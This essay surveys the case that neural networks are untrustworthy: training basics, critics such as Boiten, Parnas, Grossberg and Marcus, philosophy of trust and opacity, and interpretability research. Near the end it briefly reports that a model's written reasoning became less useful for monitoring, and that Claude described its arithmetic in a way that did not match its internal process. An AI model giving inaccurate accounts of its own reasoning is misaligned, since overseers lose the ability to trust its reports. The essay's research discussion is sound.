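# The case for abandoning neural networks as untrustworthy, and how it differs from Luddism and technophobia

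## What neural networks are and who says to stop using them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training on examples, rather than on rules written by a person. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is the method behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and most current speech and image recognition. It became practical around 2012, and much of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) uses it.

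Some engineers and researchers argue that neural networks do not deserve trust, but they disagree about what to do about it. Some would keep the networks out of serious work, others would stop people from building more capable ones, and a few write as though every use were a mistake. Most of their complaints stem from how neural networks are made.

### From one node to a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the node, or artificial neuron. A node multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, then adds the products and a constant called the bias. It applies a fixed formula, the activation function, to the sum to produce one output. A common choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−s), which turns any sum s into a number between 0 and 1.

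*Intuitive understanding of backpropagation* copies an exercise from a Stanford course in which a node has inputs −1 and −2, weights 2 and −3, and a bias of −3. The sum is (−1 × 2) + (−2 × −3) − 3 = 1, and the sigmoid turns 1 into 0.73.

Suppose the right answer for those inputs is 1. The node is off by 0.27, and training means changing the weights so that the gap shrinks. University of Colorado's *Gradient Descent* introduces the idea with a single weight, the rate for converting dollars to shekels: guess a rate, measure the error, adjust the rate, repeat. With several weights the engineer needs to know which way to move each one, and calculus supplies the answer. The derivative of the error with respect to a weight is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. The update rule in University of Michigan's *Backprop* is then

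new weight = old weight − (step size × derivative of the error).

For the node above, with the squared gap as the error and a step size of 1, the derivatives are about 0.11 and 0.21 for the two weights and −0.11 for the bias. Subtracting them changes the weights to 1.89 and −3.21 and the bias to −2.89. With the same inputs, the weighted sum plus the bias is now 1.64, and the output rises from 0.73 to 0.84. Further rounds bring it closer to 1.

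The step size determines whether training reduces the error. Boston University's *Neural Networks I* gives the example of a single weight w whose error is 3w² − 4w + 5, which is lowest at w = 2/3. With a small step size, the weight moves slowly towards that point. With a step size above 1/3, each step overshoots the point and lands farther from it than before, so the error grows.

A neural network arranges nodes in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Schiendorfer (2020), in *a worked example of backprop*, uses a tiny network with two inputs and two outputs, which can be thought of as "cat" and "dog". For inputs 3 and 1, the outputs should be 1 and 0, but the starting weights give 0.73 and 0.12. Back-propagation works backwards from errors like these to find the derivative of the error with respect to each weight. Gradient descent uses these derivatives to adjust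 the weights repeatedly to reduce the error.

Large networks differ from this one mainly in size and in how their connections are arranged. The image classifier that set off the boom in 2012, which Gary Marcus describes in *Deep Learning* (2018), had 60 million adjustable numbers and 650,000 nodes, and was trained on roughly a million labelled pictures in about a thousand categories. According to *AI beyond ChatGPT*, a large language model, the kind of network inside a chatbot, does everything by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it, although companies usually add some tuning with human feedback afterwards.

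People choose the layers, the activation function, the training examples, the objective and the step size, but not the weights, which determine nearly everything the finished program does.

Early AI researchers tried writing the rules by hand. David Parnas, a software engineer who studied under some of the field's founders, recalls in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM) that his teachers told students to interview human readers about how they told an "8" from a "B". The readers could do the task but could not explain how, and the rules they proposed failed every time someone programmed and tested them. Training a network on examples avoids this problem, but its makers cannot follow the finished network's workings well enough to explain its results. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who fear where AI development is heading, describe such a network in *Why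 does gradient descent matter?* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) as "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer".

### Keeping networks out of serious work

Most critics who distrust neural networks as engineering would restrict their use, but they disagree about which uses to allow. Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University Leicester, holds that professional responsibility rules out the current generation of large networks in "any serious application", because engineers cannot build or check them part by part. He would still allow them as components of larger systems where other software or people can reliably catch their errors, and in fields such as weather prediction, where users have always expected probabilities. He would also welcome networks with parts that engineers could understand separately, and he thinks hybrids with explicit models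 of knowledge should be possible.

Boiten's exemptions depend on whether somebody will notice a wrong output or has already allowed for it. He cannot use "serious" to mean simply that lives are at stake, because he exempts weather forecasts, which guide shipping and evacuations.

Parnas makes a similar distinction. He regards AI methods as least risky where a wrong answer, or none, does no harm, as when a phone assistant misunderstands a request. He also accepts rules of thumb inside a program when they choose among several acceptable answers, or when they speed up a search that will in any case either find a solution or establish that none exists. He was much less perceptive about what neural networks could do, and saw no reason to think them a practical way to solve problems. He wrote when the distorted letters of a CAPTCHA still kept programs off websites. That part of his column is now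 out of date, but his distinction does not depend on it.

Benjamin Recht offers a statistician's version of the same idea, which Rushton describes in *Reading Benjamin Recht's The Irrational Decision*. Recht expects machine learning to be good at recognising patterns when there should be a stable rule to find, programmers cannot write that rule themselves, data and computing power are plentiful, and the stakes of an error are low. Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence meets all four conditions. Rushton considers open-ended text generation a less contained problem.

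A critic can consider neural networks unreliable and still accept their use. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, calls large networks "intrinsically unreliable". He argues that nobody can make or validate a workable theory of how one operates, so nobody can extrapolate from limited tests to unlimited use. He proposes adding a guard, a separately checked component that blocks or corrects the network's outputs and that must be provably safe. Engineers may keep the network if they can build such a guard. Otherwise, his premise supports a conclusion much closer to Boiten's.

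The mildest position is a preference for solving a problem with rules or rigorous statistics first, when you know how. In Status-Q's *When DOES it make sense to use AI?* (2026), a programmer who built his first neural network in the late 1990s repeats a line he remembers from a textbook: "Neural networks are the second-best way to do almost anything." Networks are still an option for handwriting, speech and protein folding under this advice, since nobody has a good set of rules for them.

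### Stopping further development

A person can accept today's networks and still want people to stop building new ones. In their book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares oppose the race towards superintelligence because a capable system may pursue goals nobody chose. Their objection gets stronger as networks improve, unlike a complaint about frequent errors.

Other people want to redirect research because they expect the current method to fail. Bui (2025) argues in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that current neural networks cannot produce general intelligence at any scale and that pursuing it this way is unhealthy for the field. A company could accept this argument and still use a neural network to sort photographs.

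The best-known remark of this kind is from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, who said in 2017, "My view is throw it all away and start again." Briggs quotes it in *What Neural Nets Really Are*. Hinton was talking about back-propagation. He doubted that it would lead to networks able to learn without labelled data, and he wanted a better way of training them. He was not renouncing neural networks, though the remark sounds that way when quoted alone.

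### Grossberg and Weng: rejecting deep learning but not networks

Stephen Grossberg has modelled the brain mathematically since the 1950s. In *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence* (2025), he argues that deep learning is "untrustworthy" because nobody can explain its results, and unreliable because of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out what earlier training established. He counts these two main objections among 17 computational problems with back-propagation, a list he also presented in a 2020 lecture based on his article *A path towards Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*.

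Grossberg's alternative, adaptive resonance theory (ART), is itself a neural network. It sorts inputs into categories, each with an expectation of the features that matter. The network compares each new input with the expectation of the best candidate category. If the match is good enough, that category's weights change to incorporate the new information. If no existing category matches well enough, the network creates a new one and leaves the others unchanged, which protects earlier learning. Grossberg considers the result explainable because each category has identifiable critical features. Engineers at Boeing used ART to retrieve part designs for the 777.

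Opacity is a stronger charge than forgetting against a system already in use. Grossberg specifies that forgetting happens during training, so a company that freezes the weights before release avoids it until the next update, but the system remains opaque. He also cites a 2025 test in which leading models averaged under 5% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, but mathematics scores have risen so steeply since then that the example no longer supports his case. The claim that ART is trustworthy comes from Grossberg, its inventor. He presents his language model, ChatSOME, through heuristic explanation and earlier publications, and it is unclear how it would compare with ChatGPT on the same tasks.

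Juyang Weng, a computer scientist, also concludes that deep learning is not trustworthy, but for a different reason. Researchers often train many networks, measure them all on the test examples and publish the one that scores best. Weng argues that because researchers used the test examples to choose the network, those examples are part of its training, and nobody has tested the published network. He calls the practice misconduct. To show the size of the effect, he compares a record low error of 0.23% on a standard set of handwritten digits with an average error of 12% that another group reported.

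The argument about reused test examples is sound, and reusing them can inflate published scores. The comparison is weaker, because the two figures come from different networks and selection may explain only part of the gap. A standard remedy is to set aside further examples that play no part in the selection. Weng prefers to replace deep learning with brain-inspired networks of his own design, so he, like Grossberg, would go on building neural networks.

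### Marcus, the supposed abolitionist

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, has a reputation for wanting to get rid of them. One reader of his newsletter complained that Marcus had no suggestions "other than stop working on NNs". Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning, accused him in 2018 of hating it.

Marcus's published position is different. In the 2018 review he wrote, "I don't think that we need to abandon deep learning", and described it as one tool among many. Later that year, in an essay for Nautilus, he quoted himself as saying "I don't think we should abandon deep learning", and people tend to repeat this looser version. He added that his last company had used deep learning and that he expected to use it again. He pointed out that nobody would write a speech recogniser as a set of rules any more, or build a web browser by training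 on examples of keystrokes and screens.

He disputes that deep learning alone can lead to general intelligence. His central argument concerns the difference between interpolation, answering cases that lie among the training examples, and extrapolation, going beyond them. In experiments from the 1990s, he trained small networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers. They handled new even numbers but failed on odd ones, for example returning 14 when given 15. He found the same weakness in the systems of 2017. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted irrelevant sentences into reading-comprehension passages, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

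Those models are long obsolete, and their scores can't be used to judge current ones. The experiments also support a narrower conclusion than the one people attribute to Marcus, since a network that fails far from its training examples may still work well close to them. Marcus accepts this. In Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he wrote that deep learning is at its best where "rough-ready results" are enough, and in a later interview with Communications of the ACM he favoured combining something like a language model with the explicit reasoning of classical AI. His position on using neural networks is close to Boiten's, and he wants a wider research programme that includes them.

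### Rejecting every use

None of the better-known critics seems to have carefully argued in 2025 or 2026 that nobody should use a neural network for anything. Several people come near this position in tone. The summary of *Artificial Neurons Considered Harmful, Part 2* (Chapman, 2024) calls neural networks "unfixably unreliable" and ends, "In short: they are bad." It doesn't specify which uses, if any, David Chapman would prohibit. *no thankyou genai*, a personal page by a FreeBSD contributor, calls today's AI "just bad" but exempts what was called AI until 2014, by which time deep learning was already winning image-recognition contests.

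In practice, people who refuse to use neural networks mostly refuse generative systems, which produce text, code or pictures. Peter Mawhorter, who teaches computer science at Wellesley College, forbids his students to use them, though he worries publicly about whether he is right to. In *What Is Code Review For?*, the programmer Glyph prefers to avoid language models entirely, but explains how people who use them anyway can review the code they generate. ACCU's *Why I Don’t Use AI* gives mainly ethical reasons, including the use of copyrighted work against its licence terms, and puts poor performance second. Those ethical reasons would still apply if the software never made a mistake.

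The closest thing to a principled argument for total rejection is an undated comment by a reader of Marcus's newsletter, who says neural networks "don't belong in a system involving any kind of legitimate epistemology." On this view, once a system contains a neural network, its outputs no longer count as knowledge, and every added safeguard is another bandage. But knowledge does not always depend on where a suggestion came from. If a network proposes a step in a proof and a conventional theorem prover verifies it, the proof is as good as one written by a mathematician. Parnas, himself a critic of neural networks, allows for rules of thumb in a search, which covers the same case. To defend total rejection, a critic would have to explain what is wrong with using a network when an independent check catches every error, or when the errors do not matter.

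## Trust, reliability and knowing how a thing works

People often have to decide whether to act on a neural network's output that nobody has checked. Critics such as Parnas and Grossberg advise against acting on it because they consider the networks untrustworthy. Philosophers usually reserve the word "trust" for relationships between people. No machine deserves trust in that sense, however well it works, so the critics need a different sense of the word.

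### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Trusting people means depending on their good will towards you, while relying on them only requires expecting them to behave in a certain way, whether from habit, fear or profit. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock, and if he had overslept one day he would have disappointed them but not let them down. Baier also describes shoppers who keep buying from the local shop after somebody has poisoned the food. They no longer trust the people around them, but they can still rely on potential poisoners' fear of the new security guards.

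Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies the distinction between trust and reliance to AI. He was answering a European Commission expert group that wanted to call the technology itself trustworthy, as well as the people behind it. Ryan finds five components in philosophers' accounts of trust. If A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes B is competent, is vulnerable if B fails, may feel betrayed by the failure, and credits B with a suitable motive, such as good will or a sense of obligation. Ryan argues that an AI system can meet the first three conditions but not the last two, because it has no feelings and cannot bear responsibility. Some philosophers count a well-founded prediction of behaviour as trust, but Ryan considers it only reliance. In one of his examples, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions, so they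 can rely on him even though he is not trustworthy.

The test of betrayal is weaker than Ryan suggests. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* notes that Baier wrote that trust can be betrayed "or at least let down", and that most later philosophers dropped the second possibility. Ryan's conclusion holds without that test, because a machine has no good will to depend on.

Joanna Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. She says that trust is a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do, and that software is not a peer. She also says that people should not need to trust an AI system, because they can know how likely it is to perform its task, and good records allow courts to hold its makers to account. She and Ryan both fear that companies will use talk of trustworthy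 machines to escape blame.

None of this is an argument against neural networks in particular. Ryan's argument would apply unchanged to a network that never made a mistake, and to a pocket calculator. The critics use "trust" to mean something closer to assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain assurance as having good reasons to believe that a system will do certain kinds of harm very rarely or never, for example no more than once in a million demands. They find "trustworthy" somewhat anthropomorphic and prefer "dependable".

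Bryson assumes that engineers can find out how likely a system is to do its job. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can currently do this for neural networks with the confidence that dangerous uses require, partly because the networks are opaque. This disagreement about what engineers can establish would remain even if everyone agreed on what trust means.

### Parnas's premise

Parnas states the link between trust and understanding most bluntly, writing in Communications of the ACM that "We cannot trust a device unless we know how it works." One of his stories shows why he thinks so. Around 1964 Robert Dupchak, a graduate student at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, built a small box that played penny matching, a guessing game. It beat the other students so consistently that they thought it was very intelligent. The box only stored its opponent's past moves and played as if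 the patterns would repeat, and anyone who knew this could defeat it. Its winning record, though good evidence about games against people who did not know the trick, was no evidence about games against anyone who did.

The premise is false as a general rule, though, and the clearest counterexamples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. They still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it works. Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, cited both drugs in a 2019 article in the Hastings Center Report to defend opaque diagnostic software. He argued that much good medical practice rests on trials, and that plausible theories of mechanism have often misled doctors. He concluded that doctors should ask whether researchers have shown a system to be accurate, and should not give up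 accuracy to get an explanation.

London is right that a trial can justify prescribing a drug whose mechanism is unknown. But the trial supports predictions about later patients because they take the same molecule and resemble the patients in the trial. A network with frozen weights also stays the same, but its inputs may change. Juan Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) gives the example of a face-recognition system that works well until people start wearing surgical masks. London's argument therefore suits a network that makes one kind of diagnosis in hospitals like those in the trial, but it is much less useful for a chatbot that people consult about anything. Even with drugs, knowing the mechanism is useful. Aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain but also protect the stomach lining. Vane's discovery of this helped to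 explain a side effect as well as the benefit, and doctors could expect the same side effect from other drugs that work the same way.

A sniffer dog is a harder case for Parnas, because nobody can explain in detail how the dog's brain recognises explosives. Trainers hide samples and count the hits and false alarms. They also have to keep the locations from the handler, because a dog that has learned to watch its handler will score perfectly whenever the handler knows them. Neural networks can go wrong in the same way. Durán recalls a well-known classifier that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background. Someone who understood the classifier would have known that its good results depended on the snow. A careful tester could also have found this out by showing it a husky in the snow, but only after suspecting that snow might be a problem.

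Human experts often cannot explain their judgements either. Parnas observes that runners keep their balance without knowing how. He also tells of a German psychologist who asked AI researchers how to say "artificial intelligence" in German, attended one of their conferences, and came back with "natürliche Dummheit", natural stupidity. The researchers had been asking chess players how they chose their moves and writing programs based on the answers, but psychologists had learned not to believe such answers. So even when experts explain a judgement, the explanation may not describe how they reached it. Parnas's defence is that people can use rules of thumb safely because most of them will refuse when following a rule would be stupid, while a computer carries on. This is a good point, but it means that the difference between expert and device depends on whether something stops a bad decision,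 not on whether we know how either of them works.

A calculator's user may have no idea how it divides, but its engineers do, and Parnas's "we" has to include them or he would rule out most household appliances. Even then the premise is too strong, since nobody has the knowledge he asks for about lithium, the dog or the runner. All four cases fit a weaker premise, that somebody must know enough to say under what conditions the past performance will continue. Understanding the mechanism is often the best way to identify those conditions, but trials and well-designed tests are sometimes enough.

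Communications of the ACM's *In Large Language Models We Trust?* describes how chip makers establish reliability by measurement. They raise a chip's clock speed, count the errors, and warn customers not to run it faster than a stated limit. The essay calls the result a "safe operating range" and reports that researchers have been unable to define one for language models. It describes better prospects for networks that model smooth physical processes, citing a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous, bounded function as closely as you like. But the theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, so an engineer would still have to test the particular network.

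### Whose knowledge counts

A calculator's user relies on the engineers' knowledge, much as scientists rely on a colleague's part of a joint project. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen has argued that deep neural networks don't allow this kind of reliance, because nobody understands everything that the network has learned in training, so there is no colleague to trust. *Of Opaque Oracles* uses AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the structure of proteins, to argue against her that scientists can rely on an opaque system without this kind of trust. They can compare AlphaFold2's predictions with structures that other scientists have determined by experiment.

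AlphaFold2 is a favourable example because scientists can compare its predictions with experimentally determined structures. The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that opacity does not matter when scientists can verify an output independently, but that they often treat the output itself as a claim about the world. They then need some reason to believe the model is reliable, and understanding how it works might be part of that reason.

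People outside the laboratory are less able to judge whether a system deserves belief. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026) counts the public among those who have to make this judgment, and argues that how thoroughly they must assess a system depends on who they are and what is at stake. A defendant whom a face-recognition system has identified cannot test the system. Somebody else must have tested it on faces and photographs like those in the case, and the defendant's lawyer must be able to see the results. The maker's private confidence is of very little use to the defendant, and so is an assurance that experts understand the system.

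### Humphreys on opacity

Most of this debate uses the definition of opacity from Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given what kind of creature the person is. A mathematician can justify a theorem by going through its proof line by line. Nobody can justify the result of a large computer simulation this way, because it has too many steps and they go by too fast.

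Humphreys's definition is relative to a person, which fits the calculator, but it covers far more than neural networks. Conventional weather and climate models are essentially opaque in his sense even though people wrote their equations, so a critic who rests the whole case on his definition must abandon those models too. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which at least allows a critic to call neural networks more opaque than other opaque models.

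Neural networks may also differ in kind from simulations of written equations. In a 2004 book, Humphreys traced the problem to speed, because a person could in principle examine every step if the computation were slowed down. That would restore most of the lost understanding of a simulation, but not of a neural network. Someone with unlimited patience could confirm that the computer had multiplied every input by the right weight and added up the products correctly, and still not know why those weights should pick out a tumour. Physicists have separate reasons to believe the equations in a simulation, while the only reason to accept a particular weight is that the network did better in training after the weight was adjusted. This is closer to what the critics object to, and the engineers among them complain that a trained network has no parts they can check separately.

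### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, accept that nobody can follow these computations but argue that the results can still be justified. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Similarly, a good cup of coffee makes another good cup likely if it came from a reliable espresso machine, but not if it was a lucky cup from a bad one. On Durán and Formanek's theory, computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a computer simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

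Goldman did not require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do want reasons, and they list four sources of them:

- verification and validation, which compare the program with its mathematical model and with the world
- robustness analysis, which looks for the same result in models with different structures
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

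They consider verification and validation the strongest source and expert knowledge a rather weak one. Each source needs its own support, and they admit they cannot say where the chain of support ends.

Neural networks weaken verification, the strongest source of trust in a system's reliability. Verification in this sense requires a mathematical model of the thing under study. A climate simulation has one, but nobody has written equations that define a tumour or a wolf. Engineers can verify that their software trains and runs the network as intended, but only validation can show whether the network recognises tumours. Deciding how long a record validation would need is a separate difficulty, and a severe one for very dangerous uses.

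Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning, in *Beyond Transparency* and elsewhere. He now asks for three kinds of evidence: the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific concepts and theories that went into it, and its acceptance by the relevant communities after testing and debate. Good performance alone is not enough. He rejects a network whose developers reported about 95% accuracy in telling criminals from non-criminals by their faces, because it used no account of what makes people criminals and the result had led to no scientific debate. A critic could use computational reliabilism to reject many networks now in use.

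Being able to follow how an algorithm works is not enough either, because the algorithm may still be a bad one. A paper on medical AI, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues this against treating transparency as the cure for opacity, and recommends computational reliabilism as part of the solution.

Humphreys raised the most serious objection in 2020. A mistake may hardly change the score of a system that is almost always right, yet be so bad that people should stop calling the system reliable. If a face-recognition system with a flawless history identifies the wrong person as a criminal, its thousands of correct identifications do not settle whether it is reliable. Durán finds the challenge compelling and tries to answer it in his 2025 article by separating random errors from systematic ones. If the error does not recur when researchers rerun the algorithm under similar conditions,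 it may have been bad luck, and the system can still be called reliable. If it does recur, some of the evidence for reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and researchers should identify the problem and revise or restrict their claims.

Very few of a neural network's errors can be excused as bad luck. An image classifier with frozen weights normally gives the same output for the same picture, so a second run repeats the mistake. (Chatbots vary more, because they usually choose among likely words partly at random.) Explaining an error therefore means looking for gaps in the evidence, which are much easier to find in hindsight. Durán describes a patient whom NarxCare, a system for monitoring prescriptions, wrongly flagged for drug misuse because her pets' medicines were listed under her name. The need to test for this is obvious once you have heard the story, but it was less obvious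 to the people who had to decide beforehand whether to use the system.

Code written by people can fail just as badly. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch, because software reused from Ariane 4 tried to fit a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into 16 bits. Any competent programmer could have understood the faulty instruction, but it still ended up in the rocket's software. Investigators were able to find it afterwards and explain what was wrong. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whom Durán quotes, complains that when deep learning fails, you do not know whether to blame the program, the method or a change in the environment. This suggests that understanding a system may not prevent the first failure, but helps much more in preventing a second.

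### The double-standard charge

If a good record and sound methods are enough for a human expert, it seems unfair to ask more of a machine. John Zerilli and three co-authors made this charge in 2019, arguing that people accept a judge's or an official's stated reasons without asking what went on in the brain, though those reasons may be a rationalisation after the fact. They concluded that those who demand more of an algorithm overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Bryson also considers brains far more inscrutable than anything people deliberately build, and Crooked Timber (2026) points out that philosophers recognised opaque processes in minds and societies long before computers.

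The charge is fair against Parnas's premise as he worded it. He cannot require that we know how a device works but not how a radiologist does unless he names a relevant difference between them. The difference he offers, that people balk at stupid instructions, holds only partly, since tired or deferential people follow them too, and an engineer can sometimes add a safeguard that makes a network reject them. Bryson offers another when she explains why the law should not treat AI systems as persons. She argues that legal deterrence works because people suffer when they lose money, status or liberty, and that nobody can build a system that minds such losses in the way people do. The law can therefore deter a surgeon directly, but with a network it can deter only the makers and owners.

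Copying networks probably matters more. Radiologists have different blind spots, so a second opinion can catch what the first one missed, but a thousand hospitals that install the same network share all of its blind spots, and another copy will miss the same things. People have also had much less time to learn how networks fail than how human experts fail. Hospitals and courts have procedures for human failures, such as mistakes experts make when they are exhausted or working outside their speciality.

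These differences justify asking for more evidence before a network replaces a person, including measured comparisons of the two. They are a weaker reason to demand that the network explain each decision. A hospital could have a satisfactory explanation for every scan and still not know how often the network misses a tumour, or whether every other hospital is missing the same kinds of tumour.

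## The argument that a trained network has no parts an engineer can check

Nobody understands all the software in an airliner at once. Engineers divide it into parts, check each part against a description of what it should do, and from then on rely on the description instead of looking inside again. This works because of compositionality, the property that people can understand a whole from the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together. Boiten spent his first twenty years of research on formal methods, which use logic and mathematics to show that a program meets a precise specification. He argues that trained networks lack compositionality, and that most of what engineers know about managing large systems therefore doesn't apply to them. His argument runs as follows:

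1. Engineers manage large systems by compositionality. They build and check parts separately, and reuse a part on the strength of earlier checks.
2. A trained network has no internal parts whose meaning relates to what the network does.
3. Nobody can therefore develop, check or repair a network piece by piece.
4. Retraining a network to remove one error may add others that are hard to find.
5. Only tests of the whole network remain, and they can cover no more than a tiny fraction of its possible inputs.

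Boiten argues for keeping large networks out of serious applications because they have no parts an engineer can check. Much smaller networks are easier to check. He also predicts that further training won't make large networks fundamentally more reliable, but his argument doesn't depend on that prediction.

### A sorting routine and an image classifier

Merge sort is a standard way to sort a list. It cuts the list in two, sorts each half the same way, and merges the sorted halves. The merging step has an exact specification: given two sorted lists, return one sorted list that contains every item from both. A programmer can prove that the step does this without thinking about the rest of the program. A list of one item is already sorted, so correct merging produces correct lists of two items, then of four, and so on.

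Suppose the merging step of a merge sort loses an item whenever two items are equal. The programmer can trace the fault to a single comparison, correct it and test the merging step again, without retesting the code that cuts the list in two.

An engineer cannot check an image classifier part by part. If it labels a husky as a wolf, she can print every weight and every intermediate number, but she doesn't know what any of them should have been. She has no specification for the whole network either. The specification is usually missing from the start because engineers turn to machine learning for functions they cannot program directly, as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*.

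She also learns less from tests. Programmers measure how much of a program their tests exercise, for example by counting the statements that run at least once. Researchers have adapted such measures to networks, with nodes in place of variables and layers in place of statements. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that the results mean much, because a node lacks the clear meaning that a variable has. A set of tests could activate every node and still not reveal the error with the huskies.

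### Parnas and the two safe uses of a heuristic

David Parnas made an older argument of this kind against AI programs in general in *Why Engineers Should Not Use Artificial Intelligence* (1988). He objected to "cut and try" methods, which he argued would not lead to trustworthy products, and held that conventional analysis could solve many of the same problems. He mainly objected to heuristics, which are rules of thumb based on experience and unsupported by theory. He later recalled in *Communications of the ACM* that an early thesis had defined a heuristic program as one that "does not always get the right answer".

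In *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (2018) accepts heuristics only when the correctness of the results does not depend on the correctness of the heuristic choices. This rule allows a heuristic to choose among acceptable answers, or to speed up a search without changing its result. If a school will accept any timetable without clashes, a program can use guesswork to pick one. A route planner can try the roads that point towards the destination first, provided it keeps searching until no shorter route is possible.

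An image classifier breaks Parnas's rule because it gives its guess as the result. This rule differs from Boiten's complaint. A ten-line program that diagnoses appendicitis by rules of thumb has parts that anyone can read, so Boiten's argument doesn't apply to it, but Parnas would still reject it. A neural network that only decides which road to try first satisfies Parnas's rule, however opaque it is.

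Parnas also wants the makers of a program to document the cases in which it works. He describes a doctoral thesis about an AI program that generated parsers, the programs that analyse the grammar of a text. Robert Floyd, a pioneer of parsing, was unimpressed because nobody could tell him which grammars the program could handle, and he could prove that existing mathematical methods handled more.

The makers of a network might document its limits by saying that it works on inputs like its training data. Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun showed in a 2019 letter to Communications of the ACM that even this can be false. They tested the obstacle detector in Baidu's Apollo self-driving software, which uses laser scans of the road. They took scans from Apollo's training data, each normally with more than 100,000 points, and added ten random points outside the driving area. The detector then missed an obstacle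 in 27 of 1,000 tests, and in 24 of those 27, a single added point was enough to cause the failure.

The result applies to one version of one product, and Baidu has had years to change it. It is still awkward for anyone who hopes to describe in words the conditions under which a network is safe, because no ordinary description of a road scene would mention one stray point.

Parnas's preferred remedy is to change the problem. A laboratory once tried to build a robot that could find tools in a heap, as human assistants did on an assembly line. When its vision software failed, the engineers had the workers hand each tool to the robot, which put it away and recorded where it was. This is good advice when somebody controls the surroundings, but a car maker cannot rely on pedestrians to tell the car where they are.

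### What researchers have found inside networks

Boiten says that networks have no internal structure that relates meaningfully to their function. Walid Saba goes further in *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy* (Communications of the ACM), arguing that explaining a result means working backwards through every step to the original inputs, which requires a record of what each step means. Conventional symbolic programs can keep such a record, but Saba holds that purely neural systems cannot, even in principle.

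Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have found parts they can check in some networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned a kind of addition in which the count returns to zero after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12. The network represented numbers as rotations and combined them using trigonometry. When the researchers removed the components they had identified, the network's performance collapsed.

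Large language models are harder to check because a single node usually responds to many unrelated things. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a second network to break the activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of patterns that were easier to interpret. One pattern responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers forced that pattern to stay strongly active, the model described itself as the bridge.

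Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced sequences of such patterns in 2025. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found activity that represented Texas before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that activity with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The Texas activity is a meaningful intermediate step, and changing it had the predicted effect, so Saba's claim is too strong. But the researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

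Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) make a broader claim in the title of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the mind that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, in which specialised processes share information by broadcasting it through a common space. If language models have something similar, engineers would know where to look for information that affects many outputs.

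None of these findings identifies the kind of part Boiten wants. The merging step in a sorting program has a specification, so other programmers can rely on it without looking inside. Researchers can name the Golden Gate pattern after training, but nobody has guaranteed that it does nothing else or that it will survive further training. A shared workspace would be even less separable, because its contents would depend on every process that writes to it. It would be a good place for a monitor, but engineers could not check it separately and then rely on it.

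Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which has also given developers an easier way to monitor them. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) says that the model's written reasoning became less useful for monitoring. Written explanations were never a full substitute for examining a model's internal workings. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but internally one set of patterns had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. If written reasoning becomes less informative in more capable models, developers will depend more on interpretability methods, which still explain only part of what they examine.

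### What a verifier can prove

Programs called verifiers can prove that a small network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tested. Boiten is therefore wrong, for small networks, to call testing of the whole system the only verification tool available.

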